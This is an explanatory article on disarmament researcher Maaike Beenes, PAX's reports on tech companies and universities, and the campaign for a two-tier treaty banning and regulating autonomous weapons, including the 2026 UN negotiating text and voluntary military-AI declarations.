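# Maaike Beenes's case for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons systems

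## Who is Maaike Beenes, and what has she published on autonomous weapons?

Maaike Beenes is a disarmament researcher who worked for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, in the late 2010s. Most of her published work is about banks and pension funds that invest in makers of nuclear weapons and cluster bombs. She also co-wrote two PAX reports on autonomous weapons, one about technology companies (2019) and one about universities (2020). PAX and the international campaign it helped found want a treaty that would ban some of these weapons, regulate the others and keep people in control of the use of force.

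### The weapons and the talks about them

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. The DroneBullet, a small drone from the Canadian company AerialX, is one example. It looks like a miniature missile and is designed to take out hostile drones. People approve a set of targets in advance. After launch, a machine-vision system identifies a target from that set, tracks it and attacks, without a person choosing the particular drone. Daan Kayser and Alice Beck, two of Beenes's co-authors at PAX, described the weapon in *Don't Be Evil* (2019), an article for the Dutch foreign-policy magazine Clingendael Spectator. They pointed out that the same technology could work against other targets if it were loaded with a different target library. AerialX was then working on a version with a warhead.

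PAX usually uses a narrower definition, reserving "killer robots" for weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which requires people to understand, limit and answer for each use of force. The DroneBullet clearly meets the broader definition. Whether it meets PAX's depends on how much the person launching it knows about what it will find, and how far that person can restrict where and when it attacks. Diplomats were still arguing over such wording in January 2026. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to drop "lethal" from their draft description. It also worried that the word "identify" could narrow the scope, presumably because a government might argue that a weapon homing on any matching heat signature never identifies anything.

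International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones. It requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians relative to the expected military gain, and take precautions. The dispute is over whether anyone can carry out these duties when a machine picks the target, and whether states need new law to ensure that the duties are met.

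Most of that argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and their Group of Governmental Experts has been refining a draft of possible elements of an agreement since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025). The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block the opening of negotiations or the adoption of a text.

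PAX took up the subject before the CCW did. According to its *Policy brief autonome wapens* (2023), it first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with other organisations in 2013 and joined the UN talks in Geneva in 2014. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has grown into a coalition of over 270 civil society organisations in more than 70 countries, by its own count in *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025).

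### Her work on nuclear weapons and cluster bombs

Beenes worked on the financing of weapons producers before she turned to autonomous weapons. According to an undated staff biography on the website of Don't Bank on the Bomb, a PAX project that tracks the financing of nuclear weapons producers, she was part of PAX's humanitarian disarmament programme. Humanitarian disarmament seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people, usually with civil society and willing states in the lead. She researched investments in producers of controversial weapons and worked with campaigners abroad who pressed banks to sell those investments. The biography also says she "was involved in the negotiations" for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states concluded in 2017, on behalf of PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). That phrase could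 mean anything from lobbying delegations to reporting back to colleagues.

Her dated publications for PAX run from 2017 to February 2020, and they do not show that she still works there. In 2017 she co-wrote its report on investment in cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The press statement, which ReliefWeb carried, includes rare direct quotations from her. "It is unacceptable to see an increase of US$3 billion investments" in producers, she said, comparing 2017 with 2016. She welcomed the American manufacturer Textron's announcement that it would stop making the weapons, and added, "We will be following closely to see if Textron does indeed end" its involvement.

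The next edition, *Worldwide investment in cluster munitions* (Beenes, 2018), came out on 3 December 2018 and lists Beenes as one of the principal authors. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' summary, *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions 2018 report shows marked decrease*, investment had dropped from 31 billion dollars to 9 billion in a year, two manufacturers had ended production, and 11 states had passed laws specifically prohibiting such investment. The total counts money invested in producers, so it falls when a large company leaves the business, even if no bank has decided to divest.

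Her work on nuclear weapons includes the 2018 edition of *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, written with Susi Snyder. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Copyright* page lists her as sole author of *Beyond the bomb*, published in October 2019. It profiles 77 financial institutions that restricted investment in nuclear weapons producers, 14 more than the previous edition. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Beyond the bomb* summary places the 36 with comprehensive policies in a "Hall of Fame" and the 41 whose policies had gaps among the "Runners-Up".

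The technique in all this work is to list institutions, grade them publicly against stated criteria and wait for those with poor grades to want better ones. PAX also applied it to autonomous weapons, where it was harder to use because no treaty outlawed them. A bank that dropped a cluster bomb maker could point to a treaty that already banned the product, but each company had to decide for itself what was acceptable in work on autonomous weapons.

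### The company survey of 2019

Frank Slijper, Alice Beck, Daan Kayser and Beenes wrote *Don't be evil?*, which PAX published in August 2019. The title comes from an old Google motto. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video images. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025.

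The survey covered 50 companies in 12 countries that worked on relevant technology: large tech firms, chip and hardware makers, developers of AI software and pattern recognition, and builders of flying swarms and ground robots. The researchers sent each company a short questionnaire about its activities and policies and supplemented the replies with their own research. Kayser and Beck explained in Clingendael Spectator that a company's rank depended on whether it was developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it worked on relevant military projects, and whether it had committed not to contribute to such weapons.

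| Rank | Companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 7 | Google, SoftBank, VisionLabs |
| Medium concern | 22 | Apple, Facebook, IBM |
| High concern | 21 | Amazon, Intel, Microsoft |

Amazon and Microsoft ranked badly because they combined recognition software, drones and cloud infrastructure with military business and had made no commitment. Both were bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Microsoft had also won a $480 million contract to supply the US military with augmented-reality headsets, which it had first designed for technicians, doctors and gamers.

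How much the ranks reveal depends on why companies were placed in the bottom group, and accounts of this differ. Kayser and Beck attribute it to the missing commitment. In *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (2019), written for the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, Michael Klare described the high-concern firms as those with relevant military work that refused to answer. On either account, the survey measured what companies were willing to promise in public, so a firm could rank poorly because it ignored a letter from a Dutch peace group, or well because it phrased its reply carefully. The replies varied in substance. Google reported more than 100 internal reviews of projects and deals under its AI principles. VisionLabs, a Russian pattern-recognition company, said that its contracts forbade military use and that it monitored what its partners built.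 SoftBank wrote mostly about philosophy, but also stated that it had no weapons business.

In a sentence that Klare quotes, the authors called for companies working on these technologies to have "policies that make clear how and when they draw the line" on military use. Each company would publicly commit not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons and back that commitment with a written policy. An ethics committee would assess each new project, the company would review the possible uses of all its technology, and its contracts, especially with defence ministries and arms producers, would forbid the use of its technology in such weapons. Employees should know what they were working on and be free to object.

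These requests left companies partly responsible for human control. Kayser and Beck wrote of suggestions that companies "must help guarantee meaningful human control over decisions to use force", because each new product could slightly reduce the human role. The clearest demand for law came from one of the companies, the British firm Animal Dynamics. Its chief executive, Alex Caccia, thought it futile to halt work on autonomy itself but told PAX that "legislating against harmful uses for autonomy is an urgent and necessary matter". PAX reprinted his reply in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*.

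### The universities report of 2020

Six months later, in *Conflicted intelligence*, Beck, Beenes and Kayser (2020) turned to the research that companies and militaries draw on. They opened with the Korean institute KAIST, which started a joint centre with the arms producer Hanwha Systems in February 2018. More than 50 AI and robotics researchers, organised by the professor Toby Walsh, threatened to cut all contact with KAIST until it gave assurances that its weaponry would have meaningful human control. KAIST publicly promised not to develop autonomous weapons, the boycott ended, and the institute later adopted an ethics code for AI. Beck and colleagues took this as proof that academics can prevent such weapons. The boycott certainly won a public promise and a code, but it proves somewhat less than they claimed, since KAIST also insisted that it had never planned to build any.

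The report contains the fullest statement of the case against autonomous weapons that carries Beenes's name. It begins with why militaries want them: they react faster than people, they keep troops out of danger, and they can operate where an enemy makes remote control impossible. Against this Beck and colleagues set a series of objections, most of which they attribute to "many experts" or to legal and military scholars:

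- Handing the decision to kill to an algorithm is wrong in itself.
- The weapons might be unable to comply with international humanitarian law.
- If one of them killed unlawfully, it would be unclear whom to hold responsible.
- Attacks that carry no risk and leave no trace could make it easier to start a war, and combat at machine speed could escalate before people are able to step in.
- The weapons need no rare raw materials, unlike nuclear arms, so they could become cheap and spread to criminals and terrorists.

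The first point would hold even if the machines never made a mistake. The last two depend on how the technology develops, and better engineering might well make those problems worse.

Universities are relevant because the same research serves civilian and military ends. The authors did not object to military funding as such, and they named automated take-off, navigation and refuelling as less controversial uses. They looked for universities that both collaborated closely with a military and worked on relevant technology: sensors, software that detects and tracks objects, chips, or key parts for robots. They examined three cases more closely.

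The Australian defence department gave 9 million Australian dollars to a five-year project at the University of Queensland and the University of New South Wales in Canberra on how to make autonomous weapons behave ethically. The complaint was more about making such weapons seem legitimate than about building them, because the lead researcher hoped to shape international policy by "convincing people that autonomous weapons are a force for good". Carnegie Mellon University hosted the US Army's new AI task force, which had a project to develop algorithms that identify targets in drone footage. Imperial College London housed a hub of the British defence ministry's innovation programme and had earlier developed flight control algorithms for an experimental drone.

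None of these cases involves a university building an autonomous weapon, and the authors wrote only of risks and unintentional contributions. The Carnegie Mellon case is the most significant because it involves finding targets, which is half of what an autonomous weapon does. But software that finds targets for a person who then decides whether to attack is a decision-support system, which falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The case against Imperial is weak. It rests on a shared building, an older drone project and an assumption about the college's sensor work by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, which could not check it because Imperial declined to give details.

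The recommendations repeat those of 2019 almost word for word, with universities in place of companies. Beck and colleagues also encouraged staff and students to sign open letters and hold events. Some of their examples show how easily an institution's promise can be reversed. About 20 German universities had committed to civilian research only, under clauses first adopted in Bremen in 1986, but in July 2019 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia abolished the requirement for its universities.

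In the report, Beck and colleagues presented a treaty mainly as something scientists can help bring about. In December 2017, 116 Belgian scientists published a letter against weapons "lacking meaningful human control over the critical functions of targeting and engagement". The following July, the Belgian parliament unanimously called on its government to forbid the army to use such weapons and "to work toward an international treaty banning the weapons". Beck and colleagues considered the letter instrumental in that vote. They also recalled that scientists had helped persuade American presidents to give up biological weapons, a step towards the convention that bans them. They did not discuss what a treaty on autonomous weapons should contain, who would have to join it or how to verify it.

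### What carries her name and what does not

Beenes can fairly share credit with her co-authors for the objections listed above, the insistence on meaningful human control, and the advice to companies and universities. She does not appear to have argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons in her own name in any article, speech or interview. Her known individual statements concern cluster bombs, and the treaty negotiations she is known to have attended were about nuclear weapons.

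The two-tier treaty design, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the rest, comes from PAX and the campaign. PAX's *Killer Robots* page, which names no author, calls fully autonomous weapons "fundamentally unacceptable" and says the others need rules that keep their use within legal and ethical norms. The 2020 report does not make this division, and its examples mention only a ban. PAX's policy brief on why a treaty is feasible and what it could look like dates from June 2023, more than three years after Beenes's last dated publication there. According to PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death*, Roos Boer was the speaker from PAX when the campaign addressed the Geneva talks in September 2025. The following month, Yanitra Kumaraguru told the UN General Assembly of Stop Killer Robots' particular concern about weapons that target people.

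## What would the treaty ban, and what would it regulate?

PAX and Stop Killer Robots want the treaty to cover all autonomous weapons. It would ban two groups of them and lay down rules for the rest. The campaign's standing policy statement, Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*, describes the banned groups roughly as follows:

- weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate, or because their mission could change along the way without a person's approval;
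- weapons that use sensors to target people, even when someone does have control over them.

All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to "positive obligations" to design, develop and use them so that people stay in control. The same approach appears in PAX's *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"), a Dutch brief from around 2021.

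The two bans have different justifications. The first follows from the requirement that people control every weapon, which rules out weapons they cannot control. The second would apply even to a perfectly controlled weapon, so a government can accept the first ban and reject the second.

### What a person must know and be able to limit

PAX has tried to turn "meaningful human control" into requirements that a commander could check. In *Increasing complexity*, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) reasoned that the law of armed conflict binds people, so the people who launch an attack must be able to predict its effects and explain them afterwards. To do that, they need to understand how the weapon works and the place where they use it, and be able to limit what the weapon does.

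The user of an autonomous weapon must understand how it will behave but need not know its code. Kayser and Pletsch compare the user to a driver, who can ignore how the engine works but must know what the controls will do. Above all, the user must know what will trigger an attack. Otherwise the weapon may fire on something nobody intended as a target, such as a tractor whose outline resembles an armoured vehicle. In its *Statement on Box V*, delivered in Geneva in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots called this understanding a key component of meaningful human control and welcomed draft provisions on clear interfaces, guidance and training.

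The user also has to know whether there are civilians, civilian buildings and enemy units in the area. A weapon can correctly recognise a tank and still carry out an unlawful attack if the tank is next to a full hospital.

The limits are needed because such knowledge is local and soon goes out of date. An area limit confines the weapon to ground the user has assessed. A time limit matters because a road that was empty at noon may be full of refugees by evening. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group of Governmental Experts' draft as of 18 December 2025, also mentions the number of attacks. A cap on that number prevents a single approval from covering an open-ended series of strikes and one recognition error from recurring until the ammunition runs out.

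Limits on target type would bar autonomous attacks on objects that are lawful targets only some of the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, would allow such attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, warships and missiles. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus may be a lawful target when the user activates the weapon but a civilian object by the time the weapon finds it.

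PAX would also ban weapons that use machine learning to change critical parameters during a mission, because the weapon could then carry out a different mission from the one the user approved. It suggests that a person should perhaps be able to step in after activation. It considers none of these measures sufficient alone, and the right mix depends on where the weapon is used. More control may be needed in a city than on the open sea.

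Critics could object that this flexibility makes "meaningful" too vague to apply. PAX admitted that the Geneva talks had not produced agreement on how much control is necessary, or in what form, and saw this as a reason for a treaty to spell it out. The law of armed conflict already uses similarly imprecise terms. For example, commanders must judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive", though no treaty sets a numerical limit. The requirements above are, if anything, easier to check, because an investigator can ask whether the user set a time limit, knew what would trigger the weapon and had recent information about the area. But they have no thresholds, so two armies could both accept an area limit while one set it at a street and the other at a province.

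The vagueness becomes a serious problem if governments keep the principle and drop the list. In September 2026 Russia told a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference that human control was important but that each state should decide its form, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state could then call almost anything control. A definition can also be too extreme to be useful. The Dutch government had described a fully autonomous weapon as one that learns, writes its own rules of conduct and escapes human control. PAX answered that no army would want such a thing, and that the description left room for many other undesirable weapons.

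### Why people as targets get a ban of their own

An autonomous weapon needs a target profile, a set of sensor readings that represents what it should attack. For a person, that might be a heat signature, an outline or a face. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues on moral grounds that killing on this basis reduces people to data points. No machine can understand what it means to end a life, so only a human decision could justify ending one. Kayser and Pletsch add that AI, particularly facial recognition, is prone to bias, which puts already marginalised groups at greater risk.

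The legal argument concerns soldiers, who are lawful targets while they fight but are protected by law once they surrender or are too badly wounded to go on. A soldier who has just decided to surrender still wears the same uniform and gives off the same heat. Fences and warning signs could keep some civilians out of the area where an autonomous weapon operates, but they would not protect a wounded soldier inside it. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, including the rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also fears that such weapons would spread to armed groups and to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort.

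The ICRC and the campaign propose almost the same two tiers. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from June 2026, proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricting the others by target type, area, duration, situation and scale. The ICRC justifies the ban on targeting people mainly by the risk of violations, whereas the campaign would keep that ban even if the risk disappeared. The ICRC has also drafted a clause for this ban, under which states could not develop or use any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or any system whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines.

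Opponents can reply that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and that a machine that does not panic or take revenge might spare more civilians. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages of this sort, and that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. The ICRC counters that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair reason to distrust promoters' claims, but it proves little about autonomous weapons, because as far as anyone knows people still chose most of the targets in those wars. The Stop Killer Robots brief argues more convincingly that even if sensors could tell fighters from civilians, someone would still have to weigh the likely civilian harm against the military gain in each case. But this is an argument for human control, which the first ban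 and the regulations already require, and it does not show why the treaty needs a separate ban on targeting people.

The dignity argument would have to fill that gap, but a gunner who shells a map square does not recognise the people in it as human beings either. A weapon aimed at a tank would also stay legal under the treaty, even though it kills the crew. If machines turned out to kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, dignity alone would have to justify the extra deaths caused by banning them, and many people would not accept that. The problem of surrender is harder to answer. To target people lawfully, a weapon would have to recognise a raised hand, a dropped rifle or a dying man in smoke and at night, and it seems reasonable to require governments that want to use such a weapon to prove that it can.

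### The text that states agreed in 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text has the two-tier structure but only part of the content. Its description of an autonomous weapon is broad. In a machine transcript from the United Nations, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

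The draft's prohibitions are much narrower than those the campaign wants. The December 2025 version prohibited the use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. Both prohibitions largely restate duties that governments already have, though the second is more concrete than the old rule against indiscriminate attacks. In January Human Rights Watch objected that the draft called for human control without clearly prohibiting systems that inherently lack it. By July the draft still did not ban targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, a limit the ICRC had found in earlier versions. The ICRC asked states to include both the ban and the limit, partly so that the text would do more than repeat existing law. Neither appears in the chair's summary of the text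 that states adopted.

The provisions on control went further. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the final week of talks, lists what the draft then contained:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is legal and ethical;
- limits on scale, target type, time, space and the number of engagements;
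- an assurance that only a person can change the targets or the mission;
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

In the December version these measures followed the word "should", which in a legal text is advice.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts to the text. The final version leaves out design and development, which matters because a commander cannot add an off switch that the manufacturer left out. It refers only to humanitarian law, not international law as a whole, so it does little to regulate police use. It also omits ethical considerations and the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those four requirements had already disappeared from the December draft and returned by July.

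Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but the wording Türkiye quoted on the last day was "control and human judgment". This word order may matter because it leaves open whether software could supply the control. Türkiye also said for the record that it did not read these words as setting a new legal standard or requiring constant, direct human control. The campaign does not ask for constant control, but it does want a new legal standard.

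Human Rights Watch still thought the text was good enough to start negotiations, and the missing ban could in principle be restored during them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the CCW's members agreed in November to continue talks until 2028 without a mandate for a treaty.

### A ship's gun and ten drones

For years, warships have carried guns such as the Dutch Goalkeeper and the American Phalanx, which automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles. These guns fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, and a treaty that banned them would immediately lose the support of most navies.

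The other case is recent and much less certain. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a battlefield test to New Scientist, which published the story as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. A later item, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and still treats it as unconfirmed. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports Kokhanovskyy as saying that his company had not repeated the trial, and that the drones had no video feed or other connection once in "Terminator Mode". All these accounts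 rely on Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting.

| | Ship's anti-missile gun | Drones near Bakhmut, as described |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Incoming missiles and other projectiles | Everything the drones found |
| Area | The air around the ship | A defined area at the front |
| Duration | As long as the crew leaves it on | Presumably one battery charge |
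| View of the surroundings | The crew is on the spot | None after launch |
| Way to stop it | The crew can switch it off | No connection to the drones |

Neither ban would cover the gun. It targets objects, and Kayser and Pletsch explain that it has caused far less concern than newer weapons because it stays with its users, who notice when the situation changes, and because it responds to a few simple things in the sky. They also call such systems static. The ship moves, but its crew moves with it. The gun would fall under the second tier. If the ship entered a busy strait with airliners overhead, the rules would require the captain to narrow the gun's settings or switch off its automatic mode.

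If the story is true, the drones clearly fall under the ban on targeting people. They probably fall under the first ban too, because they had no restriction on target type and nobody could call them off if a soldier raised his hands or medics arrived. A defender could argue that the unit knew the ground, that no civilians were left there, and that a short flight over a defined area differs little from shelling it.

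The result could be different under the Group of Governmental Experts' text. Without a ban on targeting people, the main question would be whether the unit could anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires. The December draft also accepted a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism in place of a remote off switch, so the missing connection would not necessarily be a breach. Attacking soldiers who had surrendered or lay wounded would still be illegal under existing law, but someone would have to prove that this happened, and according to Kokhanovskyy there was no video to check.

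The same product can also fall under either tier, depending on what it is set to target. The DroneBullet, which attacks other drones, would be regulated, but it would be banned if someone loaded it with a target library of human shapes.

### Software that only proposes targets

Decision-support systems such as Project Maven would fall outside both tiers, because a person still decides whether to attack. Critics' third objection is therefore that the treaty would miss the military AI already connected with large numbers of deaths. Stop Killer Robots' own *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) gives this objection some support. It refers to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but when it discusses serious harm to civilians, it cites reports about "military AI more broadly", as used by the United States in Iran and by Israel in Gaza.

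One answer is to look at how much the person actually decides. In July 2024 the draft text still had a sentence extending it to weapons that need only nominal human input after activation. An officer who approves every suggestion without looking at it gives only nominal input. Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), from a British organisation that belongs to the campaign, supported the sentence because it would close a loophole for governments acting in bad faith. The sentence was gone by December 2025. The chair's explanation in September 2026 implies that a weapon falls outside the description when military personnel have themselves determined the specific group of targets. That could exclude weapons the 2024 sentence covered, because an officer who clicks through a hundred proposals in a few minutes might well count as having determined the targets.

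PAX's version of human control includes enough time for a considered decision. That requirement would cover the hurried officer if it applied to every use of force, but the proposed treaty would apply it only to autonomous weapons. If the treaty were extended to all targeting software, it would cover many ordinary military systems and would probably lose supporters, so restoring the sentence on nominal input seems more realistic. That sentence would still not cover software whose users think before they approve its output but cannot check it.

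The campaign has not quite settled which systems it wants the treaty to cover. After the November conference, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle", in a statement quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Her wording is broader than the definition in the campaign's policy, which covers only weapons that can apply force without further human approval.

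## Why are codes, pledges and political declarations thought insufficient?

Since 2018, governments and companies have adopted several sets of voluntary rules for military AI. The best known are a political declaration led by the United States, the documents of three international summits, and the policies of a few technology companies. Stop Killer Robots considers these rules no substitute for a treaty and suspects they do some harm. Defenders of the rules reply that they are already in place when there is no treaty.

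### The American declaration and the three summits

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. The first version had 12 guidelines, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Under these guidelines, governments should check that new systems are legal, build in safeguards, make the systems understandable and keep "appropriate levels of human judgement" over them. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications such as weapons. The states that joined when Washington revised the text that November included Britain, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a think-tank commentary.

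A state that ignores the guidelines risks little beyond criticism. On the day the declaration appeared, Klare said that any state could endorse it, claim to follow its principles and "then violate them with impunity", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023).

The Hague was also hosting the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. REAIM covers all military AI, including software that only advises people. States that endorsed the first summit's Call to Action agreed to keep talking and to share knowledge and good practice. They also affirmed that humans must remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI, according to a paper by the Hamburg research institute GIGA (2026). The Blueprint for Action, from Seoul, gave more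 detail on matters such as risk assessments. Pathways to Action, from A Coruña in Spain, has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, but like the other two documents it is not binding.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
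| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The number of countries that have signed the 2026 declaration has gradually risen. Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed when the summit closed. Harjani and Liu (2026), in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, counted 40 three weeks later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. Neither the United States nor China is among them.

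The drop is weak evidence against declarations in particular. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly, so a treaty would probably have met the same hesitation that week. Austria, a leading advocate of a treaty, did not join the 2023 document but signed the 2026 one, so it evidently does not think that a state has to choose between a declaration and a treaty.

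### Why the campaign wants law instead

Before the A Coruña summit, the campaign's head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, called for laws to protect civilians and said that the "unenforceable guidelines expected to result from this summit aren't enough" (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Under a treaty, members could hold one another to their duties, and many would write those duties into their criminal law and military manuals. Weapons treaties rarely come with a court or a police force, but in practice a government caught breaking one has to deny it or defend itself in legal terms, which is a modest advantage over a declaration.

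The voluntary documents also fail to draw a common line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Each state decides what level of human judgement is "appropriate". Stop Killer Robots asked in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) what the criteria for "responsible" use were, and whether Israel's use in Gaza of a system that suggested human targets would meet them. GIGA similarly complains that none of the initiatives establishes how much autonomy is too much.

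In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters story). The reported drone test near Bakhmut also involved a human, since someone chose the area and launched the drones. An army could therefore comply with Bessent's wording and still let machines pick every target.

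Voluntary commitments are also easy to leave. By July 2026 the United States had suspended work on its own Political Declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). It also voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes this reversal partly to the change of administration. States can leave treaties too, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states recently did with the convention that bans anti-personnel mines. But they had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons to the other members, while the United States could let its declaration lapse without doing either.

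The campaign also worries that talk of "responsible use" makes the weapons seem normal. It points out that REAIM is partly an industry event, with an exhibition of military AI and speakers from companies that sell it. It responded to the 2024 slogan, "Responsible AI for a safer tomorrow", by asking "safer for whom?" Pathways to Action gives the worry some support, because its opening paragraph, published by REAIM, lists better protection of civilians and "better-informed decision-making" among the benefits of military AI before mentioning the risks. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the summit that developing military AI quickly and using it responsibly "go hand-in-hand".

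This objection is the hardest to test. Armies were buying autonomous systems well before the first REAIM summit, and nobody has shown that a REAIM document led any army to buy more. The risk of distraction is more concrete. Small foreign ministries have few disarmament diplomats, and Just Security warns that overlapping talks on military AI are already wearing them out.

### Google gave up its limit and Anthropic kept one

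Google, one of the best-ranked companies in PAX's 2019 survey, rewrote its AI principles in February 2025 and dropped its promise not to design AI for weapons. Staff protests had led the company to make that promise seven years earlier, but it could still drop it without anyone's consent.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, by contrast, relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept contract clauses against "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. PAX had recommended such clauses to companies in 2019. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused the term in February. In March Hegseth declared that Claude presented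 "a significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The judges were deciding whether the Pentagon had adequate grounds to see a security risk, so the ruling does not settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

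Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep its word despite serious consequences. But the limit applied only to Anthropic's own product, and the Pentagon remained free to buy from a supplier that set no such limit. If the United States joined a treaty, "any lawful use" would no longer include the weapons the treaty banned, and no supplier would need its own clause to keep its software out of them. The treaty would not have this effect on a government that did not join.

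### What can be said for declarations

Defenders of voluntary rules say such rules can be agreed quickly. The American declaration gained its first group of co-signatories nine months after its launch, while states have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014 without opening treaty negotiations. But this argument became weaker in November 2026, when the United States wanted another five years to develop non-binding guidelines for AI weapons, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026).

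They also say that declarations attract the major military powers. This was true in 2023, when the United States, China, Britain and France all endorsed the Call to Action. Russia did not, because the hosts had not invited it. By 2026 the United States and China had dropped out. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counts more than twice as many supporters of a binding instrument as Pathways to Action has signatories. The two figures are not quite comparable, because supporting a treaty that does not exist commits a government to little, but they still make it hard to argue that voluntary documents win wider support.

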